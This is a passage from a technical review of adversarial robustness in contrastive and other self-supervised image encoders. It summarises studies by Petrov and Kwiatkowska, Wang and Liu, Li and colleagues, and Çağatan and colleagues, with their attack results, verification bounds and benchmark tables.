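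Overlap risk uses two targeted attacks on a pair of images, one moving the representation of x towards that of x′ and the other moving x′ towards x. The pair overlaps if the attacked x′ ends up nearer to the original x than the attacked x does. Suppose the two representations are 10 apart, and the attacks move x by 6 and x′ by 7 along the line between them. The attacked x′ is then 3 away from the original x, and the attacked x is 6 away, so the pair overlaps. The "adversarial margin" is the first distance minus the second, divided by the original distance between the pair, which here is (3 − 6)/10 = −0.3. The margin is negative when the pair overlaps.

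Neither risk depends on what the images show. If an attacked photograph of a car ends up nearer to another photograph of the same car than to its original, that counts as a failure, even though a classifier would probably still label it "car". Petrov and Kwiatkowska defend this by arguing that an attacked copy looks identical to its original and so should stay closer to it than to any other image. That is a sensible requirement for an encoder that will be used for many unknown tasks, but it is stricter than most classifiers need.

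### Seven encoders compared

Petrov and Kwiatkowska measured the shifts on PASS, a collection of photographs without people, and trained linear probes on ImageNet. Four of their encoders use negative pairs: the second version of SimCLR, MoCoV2, a MoCo variant with extra negatives that lack recognisable content, and AMDIM, which contrasts features from different parts of the network. PixPro and SimSiam only pull matching views together. Where the paper specifies a budget for the attacks in the table, it is an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, about 13 brightness steps. All figures are percentages.

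| Encoder | Standard accuracy | Shift quantile, 5 steps | Distance left to target, 50 steps | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 74 | 98.7 | 27.4 | 0.120 | 92.5 |
| SimCLR | 67 | 43.7 | 36.4 | 0.039 | 45.6 |
| MoCoV2 | 67 | 65.1 | 20.5 | 0.254 | 91.8 |
| MoCo, extra negatives | 50 | 46.8 | 22.2 | 0.211 | 93.5 |
| AMDIM | 62 | 81.3 | 44.3 | 0.414 | 34.3 |
| PixPro | 58 | 14.4 | 37.6 | 0.190 | 39.7 |
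| SimSiam | 63 | 72.6 | 28.1 | 0.146 | 40.7 |

A robust encoder would have a high distance left and low values for the shift and the two risks. AMDIM did best against targeted attacks but had the highest breakaway risk, more than ten times that of SimCLR, which had the lowest. After five steps, PixPro's representation had moved least and the supervised encoder's had moved furthest, yet the supervised encoder had the second-lowest breakaway risk.

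The contrastive loss does not explain these differences. SimCLR and MoCoV2 use nearly the same loss and had the same standard accuracy, but their overlap risks were 46 and 92 percent. Overlap risk exaggerates the gap because it counts only whether each pair overlaps, not by how much. The median margin was +1.2 percent for SimCLR and −16.5 percent for MoCoV2, so a slightly stronger attack would have made most of SimCLR's pairs overlap too.

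The five-step results mostly show how quickly an attack takes effect. Each step changed a pixel value by at most 0.001, so five steps could add only about 1.3 brightness levels (on a 0–255 scale) to the random noise at the start. Some of the differences in that column may therefore reflect tolerance of random noise. After 50 steps, the median shift was at the 99.9th percentile of distances between unrelated images for all seven encoders. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.05. If typical pixel values in two unrelated photographs differ by 0.3, that is at most a sixth of the distance between them, so near a typical image each encoder's representation changed at least about six times as much per unit of pixel change as it did between ordinary pairs of images.

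Even 50 steps were too few for the larger budget that Petrov and Kwiatkowska tried. The targeted attack on SimCLR left 38.6 percent of the distance to the target with a budget of 0.10, compared with 36.4 percent with a budget of 0.05. A well-run attack can't do worse with a larger budget, because every image allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.10. The published figures therefore understate how far a stronger attack could move these representations.

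The ranking also depends on the distance measure. After the same five-step attack, the median cosine similarity between attacked and original representations was 0.72 for the supervised encoder, 0.63 for SimCLR and 0.49 for MoCoV2. By this measure the supervised encoder moved least, although it moved most by straight-line distance. An attack that mainly lengthens the vector would produce this result, since cosine similarity ignores length. But raw cosine similarity has no baseline. If an encoder gave unrelated images a similarity of 0.7, a score of 0.72 would mean that the attacked representation was barely more similar to the original than an unrelated image's would be.

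One of Petrov and Kwiatkowska's results agrees with the RUSH experiments. When they applied randomized smoothing to the linear probes, the average certified radius was 39 to 76 percent larger for the six self-supervised encoders than for the supervised one, despite their lower standard accuracy. Smoothing gives a larger radius to classifiers that tolerate random noise, and Pang and colleagues also found this tolerance in their contrastive encoder. The pattern did not extend to MoCoV3 on a small vision transformer, whose radius was about a third of the supervised ResNet's.

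Petrov and Kwiatkowska also tested MAE, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images and uses no contrastive loss. Its overlap risk was about 20 percent, compared with more than 60 percent for MoCoV3. They took this as evidence that the training objective, rather than the type of network, determines robustness. However, their MAE was a large transformer and their MoCoV3 a small one, so size could also explain the difference.

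### Impersonating a dog without seeing the classifier

If a company publishes its encoder but keeps its classifier private, an attacker can still alter a photograph of a cat until its representation resembles a dog's, which may lead the classifier to label it "dog". Petrov and Kwiatkowska tried this impersonation attack on pairs of cat and dog photographs. With MoCoV2 as the encoder, the attack fooled a linear probe 34 percent of the time after 3 steps, 63 percent after 10 and 76 percent after 50.

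MoCoV2 was the hardest of the seven ResNet encoders to exploit in this way after 50 steps. The attack succeeded 90 percent of the time against the supervised encoder, 89 percent against SimCLR and 91 percent against AMDIM. Yet targeted attacks had come closest to their targets on MoCoV2, and AMDIM had resisted them best. Across the seven encoders, the rank correlation between overlap risk and impersonation rate is −0.32. With so few encoders, this can't be distinguished from zero, and it gives no sign that a low overlap risk protects the classifier.

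The distances left after a targeted attack help explain this. The median was below 50 percent for all seven encoders, so the typical attacked image was nearer to the target than to its own original. It would already have crossed a boundary halfway between the two representations. Beyond that point, getting closer to the target matters less than where the probe puts its boundary. The test also used only cats and dogs, and a different pair of classes might have produced a different order.

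### Verified bounds for small contrastive encoders

A failed attack doesn't prove that an encoder is robust. Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, introduced RVCL, which can prove robustness without labels. It takes two different images, x⁺ and x⁻, and checks whether every image within the attack budget of x⁺ has a representation more similar to x⁺'s than to x⁻'s. The largest budget for which this holds is the encoder's robust radius for that pair.

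RVCL measures similarity by the cosine, which makes the problem easier. The length of f(x) appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, so the condition becomes

( f(x⁺)/‖f(x⁺)‖ − f(x⁻)/‖f(x⁻)‖ ) · f(x) > 0

The part in brackets is a fixed vector. If the two normalised representations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), for instance, the vector is (1, −1), and the condition is simply that the first output stays larger than the second. RVCL adds this vector to the encoder as one more linear layer and then uses software designed to verify classifiers:

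1. The verifier encloses each ReLU, the bent function inside the network, between straight lines.
2. It combines these lines through the layers to get a lower bound on the final output over all images within the budget.
3. If the bound is positive, no attack of that size can succeed. A binary search then finds the largest budget that the verifier can certify.

The certified radius may be smaller than the true one because the straight lines only approximate the network. Wang and Liu used CROWN, a fast verifier, and β-CROWN, which is slower but gives tighter bounds.

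Encoders trained without attacks did poorly in these tests. Wang and Liu trained two small SimCLR encoders on MNIST digits and tested 100 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. For the smaller network, PGD failed on 20 images and β-CROWN certified only 2, so between 2 and 20 images were robust. For the larger one, PGD failed on 6 and β-CROWN certified none. After training on attacked images, both networks resisted PGD on all 100. SimCLR's training alone therefore did not keep the representation stable around most of the test images. The test was deliberately hard, because they made each x⁻ with a stronger attack to control its similarity to x⁺, so these counts don't measure how easily an attacker could make one ordinary digit resemble another.

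Wang and Liu also present a theorem that the encoder's robust radius is at least as large as that of a linear classifier trained on top. If so, a small encoder radius implies a fragile classifier, but a large one doesn't guarantee a robust classifier. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the average certified radius was about ten times larger for the encoder than for the classifier. The proof models distances to negative images with an extreme-value distribution, which describes the smallest distances in a sample, and it assumes that the negative image x⁻ belongs to a different class. Without labels, x⁻ may be a false negative, meaning an image from the same class. If it is a near-duplicate, it can make the encoder's radius tiny even if the classifier's prediction would stay the same.

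RVCL doesn't yet show how contrastive pretraining compares with supervised pretraining, because Wang and Liu tested no supervised encoder and used networks with only two to four convolutional layers. Even on these small networks, β-CROWN took about 15 minutes per CIFAR-10 image to find certified radii against five other images, while CROWN took under four seconds. Wang and Liu (2023) later added a probabilistic form of verification in *RVCL*.

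### Direct measurements of the Lipschitz constant

*Perfectly Balanced* estimated a relatively high Lipschitz constant from measurements on real data. The same measurements showed that it is more realistic to assume that the encoder is Lipschitz over altered copies of an image than over all inputs. We would expect this if contrastive training mainly smooths the encoder in the directions that the alterations cover.

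Like a measured gradient, an estimate from pairs of images in a dataset is only a lower bound on K, and it can be very loose because the pairs are usually far apart. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images are 15 apart in pixel space and their representations are 1.4 apart, a ratio of 0.09. If an attack then moves one image by 0.22 and its representation by 0.7, the ratio is 3.2, about 34 times as high. A high estimate from dataset pairs therefore establishes that K is high, but a low one is weak evidence that the encoder is smooth. Showing that a contrastive loss made the encoder steeper or smoother than another loss would have also requires a matched encoder and a correction for scale.

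A larger recent comparison measured a different property of the Jacobian. Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, wanted to know which encoders can represent how objects are arranged, and estimated the leading singular values σᵢ of 26 pretrained encoders' Jacobians. They summarised them as an effective rank:

effective rank = (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ²

Four equal singular values give a rank of 4, while values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 36/12 = 3. Doubling all the values leaves the rank unchanged, so the rank measures how evenly an encoder's sensitivity is spread over different directions, not how large that sensitivity is.

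Among vision transformers of the same size, the effective rank was 17.1 for a supervised encoder, 16.3 for MoCoV3, 20.8 for CLIP and 24.0 for DINO. MoCoV3, the only one trained by contrasting images with each other, was almost the same as the supervised encoder. Evenness has some bearing on robustness. Suppose two encoders respond equally to small random noise, and each spreads its sensitivity equally over as many directions as its effective rank. The one with rank 16.3 would then be about 21 percent more sensitive in its worst direction than the one with rank 24.0. But the encoders may respond to noise very differently, and the effective rank doesn't measure that.

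Chung and Kim also give a theoretical reason not to expect much smoothing from a contrastive loss. The loss depends on similarities between representations, so it mainly constrains the Jacobian in directions that separate one image from another. It does little to directly constrain the Jacobian in other directions, which an attacker can use.

There are methods for measuring steepness itself, even for transformers. Luo and colleagues describe a bound on the local Lipschitz constant of self-attention that depends on the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights adding up to 1. The Jacobian of the softmax at weights p is diag(p) − ppᵀ. The largest singular value of this matrix is 0.5 when attention is split equally between two image patches, but only about 0.02 when the weights are 0.99 and 0.01.

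Researchers have barely compared the local Lipschitz constants of contrastive and supervised encoders, although the argument that contrastive encoders are naturally robust depends on them. A fair comparison would require training both encoders on the same images with the same augmentations, searching around each test image for the direction in which the representation changes fastest, and dividing that rate of change by the typical distance between representations.

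## Whether contrastive encoders ignore fragile image features

Natural robustness could also come from what an encoder learns to recognise. Training on labels favours any pattern that predicts the class, even one too faint for people to see. Faint patterns are fragile because a small attack can change them. An encoder trained without labels might not learn them. In experiments, SimCLR learns relatively few of the fragile patterns that supervised networks use, but it learns other fragile patterns, and direct attacks defeat it as easily as they defeat supervised networks.

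### Robust and non-robust features

The explanation builds on Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance 1 over the dataset. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the feature's usefulness is

E[ y · f(x) ]

and its usefulness under attack is

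E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ]

where δ is any change within the perturbation budget. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but its average under attack is negative, so it points to the wrong class.

For a linear feature w·x, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the feature's usefulness by ε times the sum of its absolute weights. Suppose two features both have a usefulness of 0.6 and the attack budget is 8/255. The attack lowers usefulness to 0.44 for a feature whose absolute weights sum to 5, and to −0.34 for one whose absolute weights sum to 30. Ordinary training on labels treats the two features as equally good.

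To show that such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels look wrong to a person:

1. They took an image, say of a dog, and picked another class at random, say "cat".
2. They changed the image slightly until a standard network classified it as a cat.
3. They stored the changed image with the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs.

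The new network classified 63.3 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training. The attack may have shifted some robust features slightly towards the new class, which would raise accuracy a little. In a stricter version, every image of a class got the same new label, so the visible content consistently predicted the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent, above the 10 percent expected from guessing. The tiny changes must therefore contain information that is valid for real images.

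Networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features, which also explains why attacks often carry over from one network to another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. Attacks made for the ResNet-50 most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

SimCLR's loss contains no labels, so encoding a faint pattern doesn't lower the loss just because the pattern predicts the class. The pattern must also survive cropping and colour changes and help tell one image from another. SimCLR might therefore ignore some of the fragile features that supervised networks learn, but it could learn others, such as a faint texture that fills a whole photograph and appears in every crop.

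### What SimCLR learns from each kind of feature

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested which features different training methods can use. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues. For each image x, they

1. picked a different image x₀ at random,
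2. changed x₀ in small steps to bring a trained network's representation of it close to that of x, and
3. stored the result with the label of x.

For the robust dataset, Li and colleagues used an adversarially trained network in step 2. This network responds mainly to robust features, so the changes to x₀ are visible and add recognisable content from x. For the non-robust dataset, they used a network with ordinary training and limited the change to an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, so the result still looks like x₀.

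*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* trained four kinds of model on each dataset: a supervised network, SimCLR, MAE and a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It then trained a linear probe on each self-supervised encoder, using the same dataset. The scores below are relative usefulness, which is a model's accuracy on ordinary test images divided by the accuracy of the same method after training on the original images.

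| Dataset | Features | Supervised | SimCLR | MAE | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

SimCLR benefited nearly as much as the supervised network from the robust features but much less from the non-robust ones, which were almost useless to it on Tiny-ImageNet.

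On CIFAR-10, SimCLR responds to some of the supervised network's fragile features, unless most of its relative usefulness score of 0.433 comes from robust features that the procedure shifted by accident. If SimCLR's normal accuracy were 80 percent, that score would mean an accuracy of about 35 percent, and guessing would score only 0.125.

The test is also harder for SimCLR than for the supervised network. Supervised training can adjust every layer to pick out whatever predicts the labels, whereas SimCLR's encoder learns without labels. The images it learns from are also almost ordinary photographs, since a change of 0.5 is less than a third of the longest change that the usual ℓ∞ budget allows on CIFAR-10. Only the linear probe uses the labels, and it can use a fragile feature only if the encoder represents that feature in a linearly readable form. A closer comparison would put the same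 probe on a frozen supervised encoder trained on correctly labelled photographs.

### Attacks made for another training method

If SimCLR and supervised networks rely on different fragile features, attacks made for one should do little harm to the other. Li and colleagues found that attacks did transfer poorly between supervised and contrastive models, even when the models had the same architecture. Attacks made for one supervised network worked well on supervised networks with other architectures.

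Attacks are likely to transfer poorly between two equally fragile encoders whose weaknesses are unrelated. Suppose each encoder is very sensitive to one direction in pixel space and to nothing else. If the two directions are unrelated, an attack made for one encoder affects the other much like random noise. On CIFAR-10 images, it would typically move the other's representation only about a fiftieth as far as an attack of the same length made for that encoder, though both encoders would still be easy to attack directly.

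Attacks sometimes transfer well, though. In the RUSH experiments, images made to fool an adversarially trained supervised network reduced accuracy more than the direct attack did. This may be because adversarial training makes a network rely mostly on robust features. An attack on that network has to change those features, which contrastive encoders also use.

Li and colleagues also varied what the attack on a contrastive encoder tries to increase, and then measured the accuracy of the classifier on CIFAR-10:

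| What the attack increases | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 78.5 |
| Contrastive loss, with projection head and random alterations | 70.3 |
| Contrastive loss, with projection head only | 70.2 |
| Contrastive loss, with random alterations only | 71.1 |
| Contrastive loss, with neither | 59.8 |
| Distance between attacked and original representations | 33.2 |
| Classifier's error | 0.8 |

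An attack that maximized SimCLR's training loss lowered the classifier's accuracy by only about 8 points, while an attack that maximized the classifier's error reduced accuracy to almost zero. Li and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of how much the two training objectives differ. The result also shows that testing encoders without labels can mislead, because an attack that raises the contrastive loss may reduce accuracy only slightly and make a fragile encoder look robust.

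### SimCLR's own fragile features

The fragile features in the first experiment came from a supervised network. The result reversed when Li and colleagues built a non-robust dataset with a SimCLR encoder instead. They adjusted images of random noise until each one's representation was close to that of one photograph and far from those of others. The adjusted images still looked like noise, but a new SimCLR encoder trained on them, with a linear probe, classified 60.0 percent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. A supervised network trained on the same images classified 18.7 percent correctly, and MAE classified 10.1 percent, no better than guessing. When the images started as unrelated photographs instead of noise, accuracy was 41.8 percent for SimCLR and 22.2 percent for the supervised network.

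SimCLR therefore has fragile features that are useful for recognising real objects. Supervised networks learn few of these features but are still vulnerable to adversarial attack, so failing to learn another model's fragile features is not evidence of robustness.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not properties of the images that any good model would find. Çağatan and colleagues take this finding as a reason to test each self-supervised method separately, since results from supervised networks may not apply.

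Direct attacks confirm that SimCLR's own features are enough to make it vulnerable. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 4/255 reduced accuracy to 0.22 percent for an ordinary SimCLR encoder and 0.00 percent for the supervised network. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) also found SimCLR vulnerable without adversarial training.

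### Training on robust features alone

Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on a robust dataset produces a fairly robust supervised network. If fragile features in the data were the whole problem, the same dataset should help SimCLR. Li and colleagues made two robust versions of CIFAR-10, one with an adversarially trained supervised network and one with an adversarially trained contrastive encoder. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack at 4/255, in percent:

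| Training images | Supervised | SimCLR | MAE | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.22 | 2.33 | 3.41 |
| Robust, from supervised network | 3.52 | 0.23 | 2.73 | 2.54 |
| Robust, from contrastive encoder | 2.21 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.19 |

SimCLR gained almost no robustness. The supervised figures depend heavily on how training alters the images. In a revised version of the paper, a supervised network trained on a different robust dataset reached 4.3 percent with no alterations and 12.4 percent with random flips and crops. Robust data can give a supervised network some robustness, though much less than adversarial training does. Li and colleagues also altered the images when training the self-supervised models' probes, so a lack of alterations does not explain SimCLR's result.

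The way the robust dataset is built may explain this result better. Each image starts as an unrelated photograph x₀, and the procedure leaves the fragile patterns of x₀ in place but makes them useless for predicting the new label. This makes a supervised network less likely to use them. SimCLR doesn't use labels during pretraining, so those patterns can still help it tell images apart, and the encoder may mix them with robust features in the same output numbers. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of filtering fails to protect SimCLR, but not that an encoder restricted to robust features would be fragile.

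Such an encoder could still be fragile. Suppose every real image consists of two numbers, a and b, where the sign of a determines the class and b is always zero. A classifier that uses the sign of a + 100b makes no mistakes on real images. But if a = 0.5, changing b to −0.01 lowers a + 100b from 0.5 to −0.5, and the classifier predicts the wrong class. The attack changes only b, which contains no information about the class.

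*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights with no predictive pattern behind them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that vulnerability can have causes other than non-robust features. But their formal definition would count a + 100b as a non-robust feature, because the whole score is useful and easy to flip. Their experiments distinguish bugs from non-robust features more clearly. A network trained on images with altered values of b would learn to rely on b and then fail on real images, where b is always zero. Since their networks worked on real images, many attacks must change something informative.

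### More resistant features, less separate classes

In *Adversarial Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning Features*, Mehlman and Narayanan (2025) found that a contrastive encoder's features resist adversarial perturbations better than a supervised encoder's. But they also found that these features separate the classes less well, which limits how much they contribute to a classifier's robustness.

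Both findings fit the definition of usefulness under attack. Suppose the same attack lowers a supervised feature's usefulness from 0.8 to 0.3 and a contrastive feature's from 0.3 to −0.1. The contrastive feature's usefulness fell by less (0.4 rather than 0.5), but it is now negative, which means the feature points to the wrong class.

The safe radius in the margin guarantee, r/K, depends on both the distance to the boundary, r, and the encoder's sensitivity, K. A contrastive encoder can therefore be smoother than another encoder and still give a less robust classifier if its classes lie closer together, as Gupta and colleagues found for SimCLR.

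## Seven self-supervised models tested across attacks and tasks

An encoder has to be tested to find out whether the benefit of smoother features outweighs the harm of less separate classes. Çağatan and colleagues tested seven self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders and a supervised one under 34 attacks on ImageNet. They also compared them on nine smaller classification datasets, in segmentation and in object detection. They conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust in classification. Their tables support this for some encoders, notably MoCoV3, but not for SimCLR, the method on which Pang and colleagues based their argument. The advantage also shrinks after fine-tuning and is inconsistent in other tasks.

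### Average results on ImageNet

Of the seven models, only SimCLR and MoCoV3 use negative pairs. The others are BYOL, DINO, SwAV, Barlow Twins and VICReg, a close relative of Barlow Twins. All eight encoders have 23.5 million parameters and were trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. But Çağatan and colleagues used encoders that other groups had already trained, so their training lengths, image alterations and projection heads differ.

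The ImageNet tests used 18 per-image attacks and 16 universal perturbations. FGSM and PGD had ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25/255 and 1/255, and one version of PGD had an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The other per-image attacks ranged from changing a single pixel to searching for the smallest change that causes an error. The table shows, in percent, standard accuracy and the relative drop for each group of attacks, calculated from the group's average accuracy.

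| Encoder | Standard accuracy | Per-image drop | Universal drop | Overall drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 74.6 | 54 | 36 | 46 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 56 | 39 | 48 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 54 | 42 | 48 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 54 | 43 | 49 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 61 | 44 | 53 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 64 | 44 | 55 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| SwAV | 75.3 | 63 | 50 | 57 |

Under per-image attacks, four self-supervised encoders lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the supervised one, and three lost a larger share. Negative pairs don't explain the split, since MoCoV3 and SimCLR both use them, yet MoCoV3 did better than the supervised encoder and SimCLR did worse.

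The advantage under universal perturbations looks more general, because no self-supervised encoder lost more accuracy than the supervised one. But SimCLR's advantage comes almost entirely from its lower accuracy before the attack. Under these perturbations, SimCLR averaged 38.3 percent accuracy and the supervised encoder averaged 38.0. Over all 34 attacks, the supervised encoder was more accurate (34.5 percent compared with 32.1), even though SimCLR's relative drop was slightly smaller.

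These averages differ from the usual robust accuracy because an attack that barely works raises them, which doesn't happen in AutoAttack. Changing one pixel, for example, lowered the supervised encoder's accuracy only from 76.1 to 73.3 percent. Two attacks that search for the smallest successful change reduced every encoder to 0.2 percent or less. Such attacks nearly always succeed eventually, so the size of the change they needed would be more informative than the accuracy. A different choice of attacks could have made all the drops 30 percent or 90 percent.

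At a budget of 1/255, PGD left every encoder with 1.5 percent accuracy or less, so much of the difference between encoders comes from smaller budgets. Çağatan and colleagues included three attacks at 0.25/255: FGSM, PGD with 20 steps and PGD with 40 steps. These account for 38 percent of MoCoV3's lead over the supervised encoder in average accuracy under per-image attacks.

### Linear probes on other datasets

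The nine smaller datasets include CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and collections of aircraft, cars, flowers, food and pets. With linear probes, the encoders ranked much as they had on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the overall drops on ImageNet and on the other datasets. Average drops ranged from 51 percent for MoCoV3 to 60 percent for SwAV and the supervised encoder. A test on ImageNet is therefore a useful guide to a frozen encoder's robustness on other datasets, at least against this mix of attacks.

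The ranking changed under FGSM at 0.25/255 alone. The supervised encoder had the smallest drop on CIFAR-100 (67 percent, compared with 71 to 86 for the others) as well as on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, MoCoV3, BYOL, VICReg and Barlow Twins all lost less than the supervised encoder, which lost 49 percent, while SimCLR lost 65 percent.

On CIFAR-10, Çağatan and colleagues got a misleading result when they raised the FGSM budget from 0.25/255 to 1/255. Accuracy fell from 42.8 to 29.7 percent for the supervised encoder but rose for all seven self-supervised ones, including SwAV (from 19.4 to 47.5 percent) and SimCLR (from 37.9 to 59.9 percent). True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. FGSM's single long step probably overshot, since PGD at 1/255 reduced the accuracy of all eight encoders to 0.03 percent or less. The reported averages include the inflated scores. Without them, the supervised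 encoder would have the smallest per-image drop on CIFAR-10, though only by about one point.

Çağatan and colleagues also asked whether the damage from FGSM arises in the encoder or in the classifier on top. They compared how far an attack turns the vector of class scores, l, with how far it turns the representation, f:

D = average of (1 − cos(l, l_attacked)) / average of (1 − cos(f, f_attacked))

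A second ratio, M, compares the lengths of the two shifts instead of their directions. On CIFAR-10, SwAV had D = 3.1 and lost 79 percent of its accuracy, while SimCLR had D = 1.5 and lost 58 percent. Across the eight encoders, D and M together explained 71 percent of the variation in accuracy drops on CIFAR-10, 85 percent on CIFAR-100 and 56 percent on ImageNet. With two predictors and only eight encoders, the share explained has to exceed about 70 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level, so the ImageNet result could be chance.

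M is also a weak indicator of robustness because, like the raw Lipschitz constant, it depends on the scale of the representation. SwAV's value on ImageNet (17.4, compared with 3.0 for the supervised encoder) may be high only because its outputs are small.

### Fine-tuning changes the order

Fine-tuning reduced the relative drop of every encoder, but not equally. These are the averages over the nine datasets, in percent:

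| Encoder | Per-image, linear probe | Per-image, fine-tuned | Universal, linear probe | Universal, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | 56 | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| BYOL | 59 | 47 | 49 | 41 |
| VICReg | 57 | 50 | 49 | 43 |
| Barlow Twins | 58 | 50 | 49 | 42 |
| SimCLR | 62 | 51 | 50 | 44 |
| DINO | 62 | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| Supervised | 63 | 47 | 55 | 45 |
| SwAV | 63 | 49 | 55 | 46 |

Under per-image attacks, the supervised encoder moved from joint last with linear probes to joint second after fine-tuning, and SimCLR ended up last. The rank correlation with the drops on ImageNet fell from 0.79 to 0.12. For universal perturbations, it stayed high, at 0.83 with linear probes and 0.88 after fine-tuning.

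Some universal perturbations target a network's lowest layers, which detect simple features such as edges and change least during fine-tuning. This may be why models remain vulnerable to them after fine-tuning. An attack on a single image can exploit any layer, including those that fine-tuning changes most.

The reversal was largest under FGSM on CIFAR-10. SwAV had the largest drop with a linear probe, 79 percent, and the smallest after fine-tuning, 17 percent. The supervised encoder went from the smallest drop, 53 percent, to the largest, 35 percent. On CIFAR-100, however, the fine-tuned supervised encoder lost only 28 percent, close to MoCoV3's 26 percent, the smallest drop. These figures do not support a general ranking of pretraining methods, although MoCoV3 did consistently well.

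The evidence on fine-tuning has another weakness. In the supplement's tables for individual datasets, the rows for per-image attacks repeat the linear-probe results for aircraft and do not match the averages printed below them, so readers can't check which attacks produced the averages.

### Segmentation, detection and depth

Segmentation means labelling every pixel of an image. It is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. Çağatan and colleagues trained the same segmentation network, DeepLabV3+, on top of each frozen encoder and ran seven attacks.

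On Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs, mIoU fell by 73 to 78 percent, and the supervised encoder had the largest drop. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, it fell by 74 to 84 percent, and the supervised encoder had the smallest drop. These averages again depend heavily on which attacks are included. On Pascal VOC, one attack hardly affected any model and accounted for more than half of every model's average score under attack. Several others reduced mIoU almost to zero, where scores can differ little between encoders.

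Object detection is scored by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a model finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. On INRIA Person, a set of photographs of people, mAP fell by 75 percent for Barlow Twins and DINO, 79 percent for MoCoV3 and the supervised encoder, and 85 percent for SimCLR. Most of the difference between models came from one attack, which left DINO with an mAP of 54.9 and SimCLR with 6.8. Without that attack, all the drops would be between 80 and 84 percent.

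The self-supervised encoders had a clearer advantage in two other detection tests. On COCO, a larger collection of everyday scenes, the supervised encoder lost 67 percent and the self-supervised ones lost 50 to 60. When the encoder was trained along with the detector on INRIA Person, the supervised one lost 89 percent and the self-supervised ones lost 72 to 83. SimCLR was the weakest of the seven self-supervised encoders in all three detection tests.

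Çağatan and colleagues suggest that attacks on segmentation mainly exploit the layers added for the task, not the encoder. But experiments in *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) indicate that the encoder is fragile on its own. The paper tests DINO and its successor DINOv2, both as vision transformers, with a single linear layer for each task and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It uses two attacks, EmbedAttack, which ignores the task layer and moves the representation as far as possible, and one that directly increases the task error. For depth estimation, which predicts how far away each pixel is, the metric is root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

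| Task | Encoder | No attack | EmbedAttack | Attack on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | DINO | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | DINOv2 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Pascal VOC, mIoU | DINO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Pascal VOC, mIoU | DINOv2 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NYU-Depth, error | DINO | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| NYU-Depth, error | DINOv2 | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 |

EmbedAttack ruined segmentation almost completely, even though it does not use the segmentation layer. In depth estimation, however, attacking the task layer directly caused roughly twice as much error in DINOv2 as EmbedAttack did.

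Kowalczuk and colleagues also fine-tuned DINO to keep the representations of attacked images close to those of the originals. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under EmbedAttack from 1 to 73 percent, but accuracy under ordinary PGD rose only from 0 to 2 percent. An encoder can therefore pass a test of how far its representations move and still fail when the attacker has access to the classifier.

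Neither DINO nor DINOv2 uses negative pairs the way SimCLR does. Kowalczuk and colleagues tried SimCLR in preliminary experiments but left it out because its representations were not good enough for segmentation or depth estimation.

More recent tests of DINOv2 give similar results at a smaller budget. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) ran 50 steps of PGD at 3/255 on the smallest version of the encoder. Classification accuracy on Pascal VOC fell from 94.9 to 0.0 percent and mIoU from 79.3 to 10.5. Depth error rose from 0.55 to 6.41. Mean average precision in retrieving other pictures of the same place fell from 84.5 to 0.5. Versions with about 4 and 14 times as many parameters did no better in retrieval, with scores below 1.6 under every attack.

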